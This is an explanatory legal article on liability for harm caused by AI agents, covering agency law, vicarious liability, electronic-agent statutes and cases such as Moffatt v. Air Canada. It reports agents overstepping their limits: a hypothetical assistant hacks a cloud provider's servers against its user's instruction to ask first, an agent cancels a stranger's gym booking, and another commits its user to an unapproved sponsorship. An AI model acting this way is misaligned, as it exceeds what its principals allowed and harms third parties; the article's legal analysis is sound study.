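# Who Is Legally Liable When an AI Agent Causes Harm

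## What an AI agent is and what a liability claim must show

An AI agent is a software system that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal, with little human involvement. People and companies use agents to write and run code, answer customers, buy goods and book appointments. An agent can also delete a database, agree to a payment or get into another company's servers without a human choosing that step. If someone suffers a loss as a result and sues, a court has to decide who must pay. Judges and lawyers mostly apply older law, developed for cases about employees, manufacturers and careless neighbours. As of August 2026, Solicitors Journal had found no comprehensive liability regime for AI agents and no court decision directly on point.

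In law, an "agent" has long meant a person with authority to act for someone else, the principal, in dealings with others. An AI agent is not a legal agent in that sense, despite its name.

### From answering to acting

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) compares asking a language model to draft an email with asking an AI agent to "book the cheapest flight for my conference next week." The user reads the draft and chooses whether to send it, but may make no further choice about the flight, because the agent searches the airlines, compares prices, enters the card details and completes the purchase. The last human decision may therefore come many steps before any harm, rather than right before it as with the email.

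In the spring of 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government regulator, brought together more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives to discuss who should be responsible for AI agents. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), the resulting discussion paper, starts from three features of these systems: autonomy, planning and action through tools. Autonomy is the degree to which a system runs without human intervention between instruction and outcome. A person may approve every step or see only the result. Planning is the capacity to break a goal into smaller tasks, choose among ways of doing them and try another way when the first one fails. Tools are usually pieces of ordinary code that let the language model search the web, change a database or run a program. The tools largely determine how much damage an AI agent can do, while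 its planning may lead it to act in ways nobody intended.

Yao retells a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and went to sleep. By morning the agent had negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A chatbot could have written the message to the businessman, but Heyneman would have had to send it himself.

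### The parties behind an AI agent

Several companies usually have a hand in one AI agent. The main roles, following IMDA's scheme, are these:

| Party | Role | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the underlying AI model | Training data, safety testing, the limits built into the model |
| Tool provider | Supplies tools, such as software that clicks and types in a web browser | How the tools work and who has access to them |
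| System provider | Builds a model and tools into a working AI agent | Overall design, extra safeguards, the points at which a human must approve |
| Deployer | An organization that puts the AI agent to work for its own purposes | The choice of task, the agent's permissions, staff oversight |
| User | The individual who gives the AI agent its task | Instructions, and any approvals the system requests |
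| Third party | Someone who suffers harm and has no contract with those behind the AI agent | Very little |

One company can fill more than one role. For example, a developer that sells a personal assistant directly to consumers is also its system provider. IMDA also lists other roles, such as running platforms for building AI agents.

Much of the difficulty in assigning blame comes from a mismatch in the right-hand column, which lets the developer and the deployer each plausibly blame the other. The developer has the most influence over how the model behaves but knows the least about what people will use it for. The deployer knows the task and its risks well but can do little about the model's basic behaviour.

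### Why the claim must reach a person or a company

An AI agent cannot be sued. Only an entity with legal personality can owe a duty, appear as a defendant or pay damages. Human beings have legal personality, and the law also gives it to companies and some other bodies, but AI agents do not have it. They also own no property, so even a claimant who won against one would have nothing to collect. A court must therefore treat an act or a state of mind as that of a particular person or company, a step called attribution.

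AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) lists four states with statutes against legal personhood for AI: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The Tennessee measure became law on April 28, 2026, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy, and it excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. AI systems had no legal rights or duties before these statutes, but the statutes stop judges from recognizing any later.

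The commentary in AI Frontiers opposes such bans, partly on liability grounds. Companies are not conscious either, yet they own property, and a court can fine them. An AI agent that pursued its own goals would need money and computing power, so a court that could take those away might have some influence over it. The researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have similarly argued that advanced systems should be able to own property and make contracts. Opponents worry that personhood would reduce human accountability, because a firm might shift the blame to an AI "person" with no money. The commentary does not recommend personhood for today's language models, and the debate has no practical effect for a victim in 2026.

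A defendant may still try to argue that the software acted by itself. Air Canada argued something similar in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after a customer followed wrong refund advice from its chatbot. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2024), the airline said it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot." The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia called this argument "remarkable" and ordered a partial refund, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Yao explains that California's AB 316 has since barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading its autonomous operation as a standalone defence.

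That rules out one defense but doesn't settle who pays. Moffatt brought his claim against one company, but a person harmed by an AI agent may have five possible defendants. Each can accept that some human or company must be liable while denying that it is the one.

### Liability by agreement and liability by law

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology, issued a non-binding statement on AI harms in July 2026. According to Whittaker's summary in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the statement starts from the distinction between liability that people take on voluntarily, chiefly by contract, and liability that the law imposes whether or not they agreed, chiefly through tort. Tort is the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract.

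The companies in the table can divide much of the risk among themselves by contract. They can promise a level of performance, cap what they will pay, or agree that one will cover the other's losses. IMDA gives the example of a company whose AI agent buys goods while staff review the purchases only once a week. The company can write into its purchase contracts a right to cancel within the week. Consumers have less bargaining power and tend to get terms that leave the risk with them. Statutes such as Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act limit disclaimers in certain cases.

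A contract rarely helps a third party. Under the doctrine of privity, ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it or owe anything under it. Suppose a developer promises a system provider that its model is safe, and the resulting AI agent leaks a stranger's bank details. The stranger cannot sue on that promise because it was made to the system provider. The stranger also never accepted the system provider's disclaimers, so they ordinarily don't bind the stranger. The stranger must instead rely on tort law or a statute.

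Tort liability is of two broad kinds, fault-based and strict. Fault-based liability requires proof that the defendant did something wrong. The main example is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care that was owed to the victim. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness, though the claimant must still link the harm to the defendant. Under product liability, for instance, makers and sellers are liable for harm that a defective product causes, and the victim must prove the defect and the harm but not carelessness. An older example is *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case of 1868 in which a landowner was liable, negligent or not, after water from his burst reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. Vicarious liability, meaning liability for a wrong committed by someone else, has features of both kinds, because an employer may be liable without being at fault, but only if an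 employee did something wrong.

A claimant in negligence has to establish four things:

1. Duty: the defendant owed this claimant a duty of care. Singapore's courts look at whether harm was reasonably foreseeable, whether the relationship between the two was close enough (lawyers call this proximity), and whether any reason of policy speaks against a duty.
2. Breach: the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of reasonable care.
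3. Causation: the breach caused the loss. The usual test is whether the loss would have happened "but for" the breach.
4. Remoteness: the type of harm was reasonably foreseeable. The exact manner in which it came about generally need not have been.

The claimant must also prove the amount of the loss, and the claim fails if any one element is not proved. English and American courts have long been reluctant to allow recovery in negligence for pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. AI agents that work on screens will cause a lot of this kind of loss.

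How far the law should go beyond fault depends on what liability is for. IMDA's group agreed on four considerations. Compensation means restoring victims, as far as money can, to where they were. Deterrence gives those who build and use AI agents a reason to be careful. Accountability puts the cost on whoever took on an obligation or was at fault. The fourth consideration is innovation, since heavy liability can keep useful products off the market. These aims conflict when everyone has been careful but a stranger still loses money. Somebody would have to pay to compensate the victim, but accountability gives no basis for choosing who. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes the choice between strict liability and a duty to take reasonable precautions as a core dispute. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law,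 American judges who see AI as socially useful will probably not hold its makers strictly liable.

### Alice and the midnight booking

IMDA built its discussion around an invented case, which is useful because almost everyone in it behaves well.

Company Y sells an AI personal assistant, an agent that operates a computer much as a human would. Y's terms of use allow everyday activities such as booking restaurants and forbid illegal ones. They also include a disclaimer that users remain responsible for the agent's actions and that it may sometimes act unexpectedly.

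Alice uses the assistant for her errands. She gives it a secure link to a document, hosted by a cloud provider, Z, that contains her name, phone number and credit card details. The card has a payment limit. With every new task, she also tells the assistant to ask her permission before it handles sensitive tasks or takes high-impact actions, unless she has explicitly said otherwise. For example, it should check with her before it buys anything or opens sensitive data that she has not already authorized.

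She tells it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. At that time, Z's service is unexpectedly down for maintenance, as its service agreement permits, and the agent cannot open the document. The agent hacks into Z's servers to get the data, despite Z's industry-standard security. The intrusion causes Z more downtime and financial loss. It also makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers later lose money to identity thieves.

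Just before the break-in, the agent wrote in its reasoning that this was a high-impact action that called for Alice's consent, but that Alice was asleep and the class might soon be full. This text is weaker evidence than a confession because a language model generates such explanations as it generates any other text, and they may not accurately reflect what produced the action.

Z and the people whose documents were leaked want compensation. The possible defendants are Alice as user, Y as system provider, the model developer, and the tool provider whose software carried out the clicks. There is no separate deployer. IMDA's group briefly considered calling Alice the deployer because she set the agent's goals and limits, but kept her as a user.

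In a real lawsuit, it could matter that Alice had already authorized the agent to read this document. Her example about unauthorized data therefore does not quite cover what happened, and she would have to rely on the broader words about high-impact actions. It could also matter that Z, which the group treats as a third party, hosts Alice's file under terms of service. Depending on those terms, Z may have a contract claim against her that the strangers lack.

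### The gym in Australia

Something similar reportedly happened three months after the paper appeared, when an AI assistant altered bookings in a gym's system. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency responsible for cyber security, summarized an ABC News report of August 10 about the incident (ASD, 2026). According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, a man identified as Andrew was using OpenClaw, a program that turns an AI model into a personal assistant, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. He asked it to book his morning workouts, and it found a way around the gym's limits and reserved classes months ahead. Then he asked whether it could move him up a waitlist. The booking software did not properly check who was entitled to cancel a reservation, so the agent was able to remove the person in first place, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. He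 asked it to put the other customer back, but it could not.

The story rests largely on Andrew's own account, and many readers were suspicious because he works for a company that sells AI products. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said that the latest models from the leading laboratories usually refuse to do such things. Still, the pattern is familiar. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) groups the gym incident with dozens of other breaches. In one of them, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, improvising the means to a goal that humans had chosen.

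The gym case would fail as a lawsuit, because a court could hardly put a figure on the loss of a place in a queue. It also differs from Alice's case in more than scale. Alice asked for something that need not have hurt anyone, and she told her assistant to check with her first. Andrew asked to get ahead of other people in a queue, and the published accounts mention no such instruction. The gym's software was also unprotected, while Z's defences were up to standard.

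The legal routes differ in how they treat facts like these. If no human meant the break-in, a court has to decide whose knowledge and intention to consider. It may also have to decide whether an act against Alice's instructions still counts as hers, or as Y's, and whether a stored record of those instructions shifts the loss from one to the other. Another issue is whether the victims must show that somebody was careless. If everyone was careful and nobody could have foreseen what the AI agent would do, someone still has to bear the loss, perhaps the people whose documents were leaked.

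## Agency law: treating the AI agent's act as the deployer's own

A company that sends an employee to buy stock usually cannot refuse to pay because it dislikes the price the employee agreed to. Under agency law, the rules on acting for someone else, the employee's deal is the company's contract. One way to decide who is liable for an AI agent is to extend that rule to software, so that whoever deploys the agent is legally responsible for what it does.

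### The case for holding the deployer to it

Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that the law should treat an AI agent's act as the deployer's own. A company would be liable for the mistakes of people it hired to write summaries, and it would be bound by a contract that a human representative signed in its name. If it were not equally responsible when software did the same work, it would have a reason to replace staff with software even where the software made more mistakes, because other people would bear the losses. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who similarly argue that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one.

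Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give another reason to hold principals to what their legal agents agree. Principals who could walk away would keep the profitable contracts and disown the rest, and third parties could never rely on a legal agent. The rule also helps principals, because a supplier that cannot count on payment for an AI agent's orders will stop accepting them, and the AI agent is then no use for ordering. Schneier has the same worry about a partnership between Visa and OpenAI to build AI agents that shop for people, and asks why anyone would trust the system if Visa won't take responsibility for a purchase the customer did not want.

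The deployer is also usually better placed to prevent harm than a supplier who receives the agent's order. The deployer chose the task, set the agent's permissions and hopes to profit from the result, while the supplier sees only the order.

### Authority and the overspent order

Even when the agent is human, agency law does not hold the principal legally responsible for everything the agent does. The standard American account is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of case law. It is not a statute, but courts often follow it. The Restatement describes agency as a relationship in which the principal and the agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

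Actual authority covers what the principal has indicated the legal agent may do, as the legal agent reasonably understands it when acting. No principal spells out everything, so this includes implied authority to take the steps the job requires. Desai and Riedl give the example of a boss who tells an assistant that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, without mentioning a courier or a price. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant probably still had authority to choose FedEx, because a reasonable person in that position could think the urgency justified the higher price.

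Apparent authority protects third parties who reasonably believe, because of something the principal said or did, that someone has authority to act for the principal. A person cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have authority. A principal ratifies an unauthorized act by approving it afterwards, either expressly or by conduct such as keeping the goods. The principal must know the important facts and cannot ratify only the favorable parts of a contract.

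Suppose a dental clinic lets an AI agent order its supplies, with a limit of $5,000 per order, and the AI agent orders $8,000 worth of gloves. A human buyer with the same limit would have had no actual authority to place the order. The supplier could still demand payment if the clinic had introduced the buyer as its purchaser and never mentioned a limit, but not if the supplier knew about the limit. Even then, the clinic would ratify the purchase if it found out about the order and used the gloves.

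The clinic therefore bears most of the risk when its buyer exceeds a limit the supplier didn't know about. After paying the supplier, the clinic could try to recover its loss from a human buyer who had disobeyed. It can't recover anything from an AI agent, so it would need a claim against the system provider, whose terms may well exclude one.

Sebastian Heyneman's sponsorship deal in Davos shows how uncertain the answers can be. Asking an AI agent for a speaking slot or some meetings hardly implies permission to spend 24,000 francs. The organizers might still have reasonably believed the agent had that permission, depending on what Heyneman himself had done to present it as his negotiator, such as letting it write from his own account.

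### Why the software counts as an instrument

All of this assumes a legal agent, and under the Restatement a computer program cannot be one. A comment to section 1.04 describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Software lacks the legal personality that a legal agent needs. Desai and Riedl add that software cannot consent to the relationship and does not respond to the penalties that discipline human legal agents, such as lost pay or a lawsuit for disloyalty.

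Kolt calls this the apparent consensus but notes that it has little support in the Restatement. The comment qualifies its description of programs as instrumentalities with the words "at present," and the Restatement cites only one article, from 2000, in support. Other scholars disagree with the comment. Matthew Scherer argues that agency law has always accounted for legal agents who use judgment and sometimes defy their instructions, a description that also fits AI agents. Samir Chopra and Laurence White think the case for applying agency law grows with the autonomy of the software. Simon Chesterman, by contrast, argues that agency law stops being useful in the cases where an AI system's speed and autonomy cause the most trouble, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond actual or apparent authority.

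Treating an AI agent as an instrument can easily leave the deployer worse off. Unlike a human buyer, an instrument such as a typewriter has no authority to exceed, so whoever types an order on it has placed that order. If the clinic's AI agent is only an instrument, the order for gloves is the clinic's own, and the $5,000 limit is a setting that failed rather than a limit on the agent's authority. To escape the contract, the clinic would have to rely on ordinary contract law, chiefly the rules on mistake, which give little help against a supplier who had no reason to suspect anything.

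The weak point of this reasoning is the comparison with a typewriter. It works well for a program that reorders gloves when stock falls below a set number, but an AI agent that negotiates may agree to terms that nobody at the clinic considered. Kolt argues that the older picture of a machine simply following its programming no longer describes the technology. Still, a rule that puts the loss on the clinic does not depend on that picture, because it can rest on the clinic's decision to let the software order in its name.

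### Statutes on electronic agents

Legislatures dealt with automated contracts long before language models, without making software a legal agent. The main American text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 (UETA), which every state except New York has adopted in some form. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that a person uses to start an action or respond to one without an individual's review. The official comments call such a program that person's tool.

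Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or looked at the terms. An electronic agent and an individual can also form a contract. The section removes the objection that no human mind was present when the machines agreed. Other law determines what the terms are and whether one side can escape them.

Section 10 covers changes and errors in transmission, and it mostly protects people who deal with an electronic agent rather than the agent's deployer. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 100 instead of 10, may undo the transaction if the system offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must promptly report the mistake, return or destroy what they received as instructed, and not have benefited from it. The clinic cannot use this rule because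 its own AI agent made the error. Where neither this rule nor an agreed security procedure applies, the parties' contract and the general law, including the law of mistake, govern.

A narrower provision in the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents a contract from being denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent took part in forming it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. The Act does not explain when an action is attributable, which is the only question in the clinic's dispute.

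UETA's drafters wrote in their 1999 comments that programs might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, not just automatically. They suggested that courts could read the definition of an electronic agent accordingly, but wrote no separate rule for a program that does something its user never expected.

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) is a template from the United Nations body for international trade law, and it binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. It lets the parties agree on how to attribute the actions of an automated system. If they have not agreed, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. However, the other party may not rely on an action if the person to whom it is attributed could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that this person did not expect it.

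Under this rule, the clinic has to pay for the $8,000 glove order because it would look ordinary to a supplier, even if it surprised the clinic. If the AI agent had ordered $8 million worth of gloves for two dentists, the supplier should have realized something was wrong and could not enforce the contract. The rule protects sellers who honestly rely on an order and stops them from profiting from an obvious malfunction. It will be hard to apply when two automated systems deal with each other and no person notices anything at the time, as in *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore dispute over cryptocurrency trades.

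### What courts have decided so far

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision about a chatbot, is often cited as the leading authority for holding deployers liable for AI. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death in November 2022. The airline's chatbot told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the actual policy, which did not allow the discount after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued, among other things, that Moffatt could have read the linked page. The British Columbia tribunal saw no reason he should have trusted one part of the website over another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

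The tribunal wrote that Air Canada was in effect arguing that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions." Schneier attributes those words to the airline itself. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, because Air Canada owed him a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal did not hold that the chatbot was the airline's legal agent or that its answer formed a contract, and it did not need to consider a program that takes actions. Its decisions do not bind other courts.

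In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California, the alleged legal agent is a company, Workday, whose software employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley, who says that employers using the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sued Workday for race, age and disability discrimination. Workday was not the employer, but the federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the claim go ahead on the theory that employers had delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday by letting it decide whom to reject. She did not accept the separate argument that Workday was an employment agency.

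Agency law works in an unusual direction here. It may make the software's vendor directly liable because the vendor took over part of the employers' job, rather than making the employers liable for the software. For AI agents in general, this would allow a claim against the system provider as well as the deployer, at least where a statute covers legal agents, as these do.

The theory has survived, but no court has tested it on the facts. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that on June 22, 2026, Lin mostly refused to dismiss the latest version of the complaint. She let California's discrimination law apply to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs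 such as gaps in their employment.

Workday denies the allegations. On November 10, it asked the judge to stop applicants from suing as a group, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge," as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. The company argues that two different firms built the disputed features and that each customer switches them on and configures them. If that is right, it could also matter for the agency theory, since one employer may have delegated much more than another. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the hearing on whether to break up the age group is set for March 9, 2027, and that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

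In June 2026, a German court went further on liability for AI statements. By Schneier's account, it held Google liable for the AI summaries that appear above search results, calling them "above all an expression of Google's business activities." Google could not avoid liability by arguing that users can check the facts or that they know not to trust AI blindly. Ordinary search results mainly point to what other people have written, but the summaries rewrite it, which makes Google more like a newspaper than a telephone company. The court did not need a theory of agency because it treated the summaries as Google's own words.

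The ruling may not stand, and it concerns published text, not an AI agent that buys or deletes something. If it stands, the cost could be large. Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of the summaries and calculates that 16,000 wrong ones appear every second. That figure is too high because it assumes every Google search produces a summary, but a much smaller number would still lead to many claims.

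### Loyalty, discretion and payment limits

Some scholars use agency law more loosely, as a guide to what tends to go wrong when one party acts for another. Kolt does this without arguing that courts should apply agency law directly to AI agents. The first problem is getting information from the agent. A human agent must tell the principal about facts that matter to the job, including the agent's own breaches of duty. An AI agent is hard to hold to that standard because researchers cannot yet reliably establish what a model "knows" or whether its reports are accurate.

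Discretion is an even harder problem. Kolt gives the example of an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. The instruction leaves open which platform to use, what to sell, whom to target and what kinds of marketing are acceptable. A human legal agent has to interpret such an instruction reasonably and sometimes has to ask for clarification. AI agents could do the same if developers trained them to be unsure of what their users want, but an assistant that keeps asking questions saves its user less work.

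Loyalty is another problem. An AI agent may have no interests of its own, but the company that built it does. That company might use a customer's confidential information for marketing without the customer noticing the conflict of interest. The usual remedies are bonuses, supervision and penalties. Kolt expects them to work badly on software that money doesn't motivate and that acts too fast for anyone to watch.

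Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, think this overlooks the controls that already exist. An AI agent reaches the outside world largely through application programming interfaces (APIs), which set out what one program must send to another to get a given response, and the receiving program can refuse. In their example, a historian asks an AI agent to buy any books on an obscure theory and sets no maximum price. The agent finds a copy for $24 million, the result of a price war between two sellers' algorithms, and tries to buy it. The card company declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit. For smaller purchases, she could set up an alert or dispute the charge afterwards. Sellers can also block AI agents that cause too many disputed payments. Desai and Riedl conclude that online commerce can verify buyers and enforce spending limits better than a seller who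 has to take a human representative's word.

Desai and Riedl are persuasive about shopping on established sites. But a card limit would not have stopped the glove order, because the card company's system checks whether the clinic can pay $8,000, not whether it wanted to. Heyneman's AI agent made its promise in a conversation, where no payment system could block it, and the gym's booking software let a stranger's assistant cancel another customer's place. Desai and Riedl note that OpenClaw, the program in the gym incident, can run any command a person could type into the computer, so it can get around barriers that depend on the agent not knowing about other services. They also rely heavily on safety training, and cite case studies in which malicious users had started all of OpenClaw's harmful behaviour, but Andrew was only trying to get into an exercise class.

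The two articles are closer than Desai and Riedl's criticism of Kolt suggests. Desai and Riedl reject the idea that an AI agent is a legal agent, while Kolt leaves that question open. Like Kolt, Desai and Riedl want developers to build loyalty into these systems, since, as they admit, computer science has no developed account of conflicts of interest. They disagree with Kolt about how much the existing infrastructure can do. A liability rule is needed only when that infrastructure fails to stop a bad transaction. A court then has to decide who pays, and for an ordinary purchase the deployer is the natural answer.

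### When the victim is a stranger

That answer depends on a transaction. The supplier shipped the gloves because it saw an order from the clinic. Z, the cloud provider whose servers Alice's assistant broke into, never dealt with the assistant in the belief that Alice had approved a break-in, so apparent authority does not help it. As Kolt explains, the Restatement makes a principal liable for a legal agent's wrong if it was within the agent's actual authority or if the principal later ratified it. But Alice had told her assistant to ask before taking high-impact actions, and nothing suggests that she approved of the intrusion afterwards.

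Calling the assistant an instrument does not settle who is liable either. An order for gloves carries the clinic's name, so it is easy to see whose order it is, but a break-in carries no name. Alice gave the assistant its task, but Y built it and had far more control over how it worked, and each could say that the other was the one using the instrument. Even if a court decided that the act was Alice's, Z would usually also have to show that she acted intentionally or carelessly, and she may have done neither.

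False statements about strangers are easier to treat as the deployer's own. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario over a summary that wrongly identified him as a sex offender. The summary could harm him whether or not he had any dealings with Google. But Google had set out to publish summaries, and this was one of them, whereas nobody set out to break into Z's servers.

Agency law could also reward the wrong behaviour. Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver's warning that, if liability depends on how much control a principal has, operators of AI programs could avoid it by not controlling them. Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who can pay for it. Under the Restatement, a principal can also be liable for negligence in selecting, supervising or controlling the legal agent. This liability covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts whether that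 limit suits systems that are so hard to predict. Employers face a wider rule and can be liable even for some acts they expressly forbade.

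## Vicarious liability: answering for an AI agent as for an employee

If a delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue both the driver and the driver's employer. The employer cannot defend itself by showing that it hired carefully, trained the driver well and banned dangerous driving. American lawyers often call this form of vicarious liability *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer." This doctrine appeals to people who want a company to pay for the harm its AI agent does, even if nobody at the company was careless.

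### How the employer rule works

Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, divides vicarious liability into three parts. First, the employee must have committed a tort. Second, the employer's liability is added to the employee's, so the employer owes nothing if the employee did nothing wrong. Third, an employer who pays typically has a right to recover the money from the employee.

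The wrongdoer must also be an employee rather than an independent contractor (someone in business on their own account). Courts have no single test for this. They consider how much control the employer has over the work, who supplies the equipment, who can hire helpers, and who bears the financial risk and stands to profit.

Finally, the employee must have committed the tort in the course of employment. Judges distinguish a detour, which is close enough to the job, from a "frolic," which is not. A driver who leaves the route to buy lunch is probably on a detour, while one who borrows the van for a weekend at the beach is on a frolic. Breaking the employer's rules does not by itself make an act a frolic, because an employee can do authorized work in a forbidden way, as when a driver speeds against orders while delivering parcels.

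Courts differ on how close the link to the work must be. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. An American appeals court went further in the victim's favor in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968). A drunk Coast Guard sailor turned some wheels on the wall of a drydock for no apparent reason, and the ship fell against the dock and damaged it. He was not trying to serve the government, and nobody could have foreseen that particular act. The court still held the government liable, because damage by sailors crossing the drydock drunk was a characteristic risk of running ships. It would have decided differently if he had damaged property in the street on his way back. The Supreme Court of Canada reasoned similarly in *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), where it held a non-profit organization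 liable for an employee who sexually abused children in its residential home.

### Why apply it to software

Huberman argues that, without vicarious liability, a person who causes an accident while doing a task may be liable, but a person who deploys a machine for the same task may owe nothing if its harmful behaviour was unforeseeable. Yet deployers choose these machines because the machines can work out how to reach a goal on their own. Huberman would therefore make the deployer liable when the machine's outward behaviour falls short of what the law expects of a reasonable person, as long as the harm is linked to the machine's assigned task.

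The victim would not have to find the human error behind the machine's behaviour, such as poor training data or a manager granting too many permissions. Some members of IMDA's group thought finding that error could be nearly impossible for a component built by machine learning.

There are also economic reasons to hold the deployer liable. Besides controlling the AI agent's work and profiting from it, as in the argument from agency law, the deployer can insure against accidents and include the premium in its prices. Uncertain cover weakens the insurance argument, at least for now. In its *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co warns of "silent AI" exposure, where a policy neither clearly covers nor excludes a loss from AI-assisted decisions. A deployer with such a policy may learn whether it is covered only after a loss.

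*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) questions whether the comparison with employment works. If an AI agent screens job applicants by itself and does something unforeseeable, the employer may lack the control that the rule requires. But the Coast Guard had no real control over its drunk sailor either. The rule depends mainly on whether the employer was entitled to direct the work, and a deployer can usually change an AI agent's instructions, remove its permissions or switch it off.

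According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), liability deters nothing if the human behind an AI agent could not practicably have prevented the harm. Liability can't encourage precautions that no one could practicably take, but a company that expects to pay for accidents may use AI agents for fewer risky jobs. The victim needs compensation whether or not liability deters harm.

### A tort needs someone who owes a duty

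The driver who hit the cyclist broke a duty that the law imposes on drivers. An AI agent owes no legal duties, so it cannot commit a tort for which its deployer could be vicariously liable.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce accepted this reasoning in its July 2026 statement. According to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system's actions or failures, because the system is not a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable if a human employee uses AI wrongfully, for example by carelessly passing on its output unchecked. This form of liability is less useful for harm caused by AI agents than by chatbots, because an agent that works overnight may have no employee checking its work.

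Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) predicts that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's non-binding legal statement on AI harms will be highly influential. Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior judge, chaired the Taskforce when it published the statement, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026).

### The hospital that cannot blame its supplier

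The Taskforce's final statement adds to the consultation draft a discussion of non-delegable duties, which stay with an organization whoever performs the work. Examples in *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) include an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to its patients. Such duties are rare, as Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) note in *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability*, but they can also arise in prisons, care homes and schools.

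In the Taskforce's example, an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, buys an AI diagnostic tool from a developer, and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care that the trust has taken on. It may be able to recover from the developer some or all of what it pays the patient, under the purchase contract or the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

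This avoids the problem with vicarious liability, because the trust is liable for breaking its own duty and the software does not need to have committed a tort. But it may not help if everyone was careful. If a doctor reasonably relies on the tool and its error harms a patient, a claim based on the doctor's negligence is likely to fail, as Clyde & Co explains. The trust could still be liable if the developer had been careless. If the developer had also taken reasonable care, the outcome is less clear. The leading case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), as Bishop and Richards-Gaskin summarize it, makes an organization liable for the negligence of a contractor that performs part of its functions, and a developer is not negligent for missing a defect that no reasonable developer would have caught.

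A hospital also has a relationship of care with its patients before anything goes wrong. Z, the cloud provider in Alice's case, had no such relationship with the company that built her assistant.

### Real duties or hypothetical ones

*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe 2025, Institute for Law & AI) discusses two ways to supply the missing tort. One is to impose legal duties on AI agents themselves, making them "legal actors" with duties but not necessarily rights. An AI agent could then commit a real tort, and the employer rule could apply.

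O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) develop the idea in *Law-Following AI*, mainly because they want developers to build AI agents that refuse illegal orders, and an agent can follow the law only if some law applies to it. *Law-Following AI* compares the change to the invention of corporate personhood.

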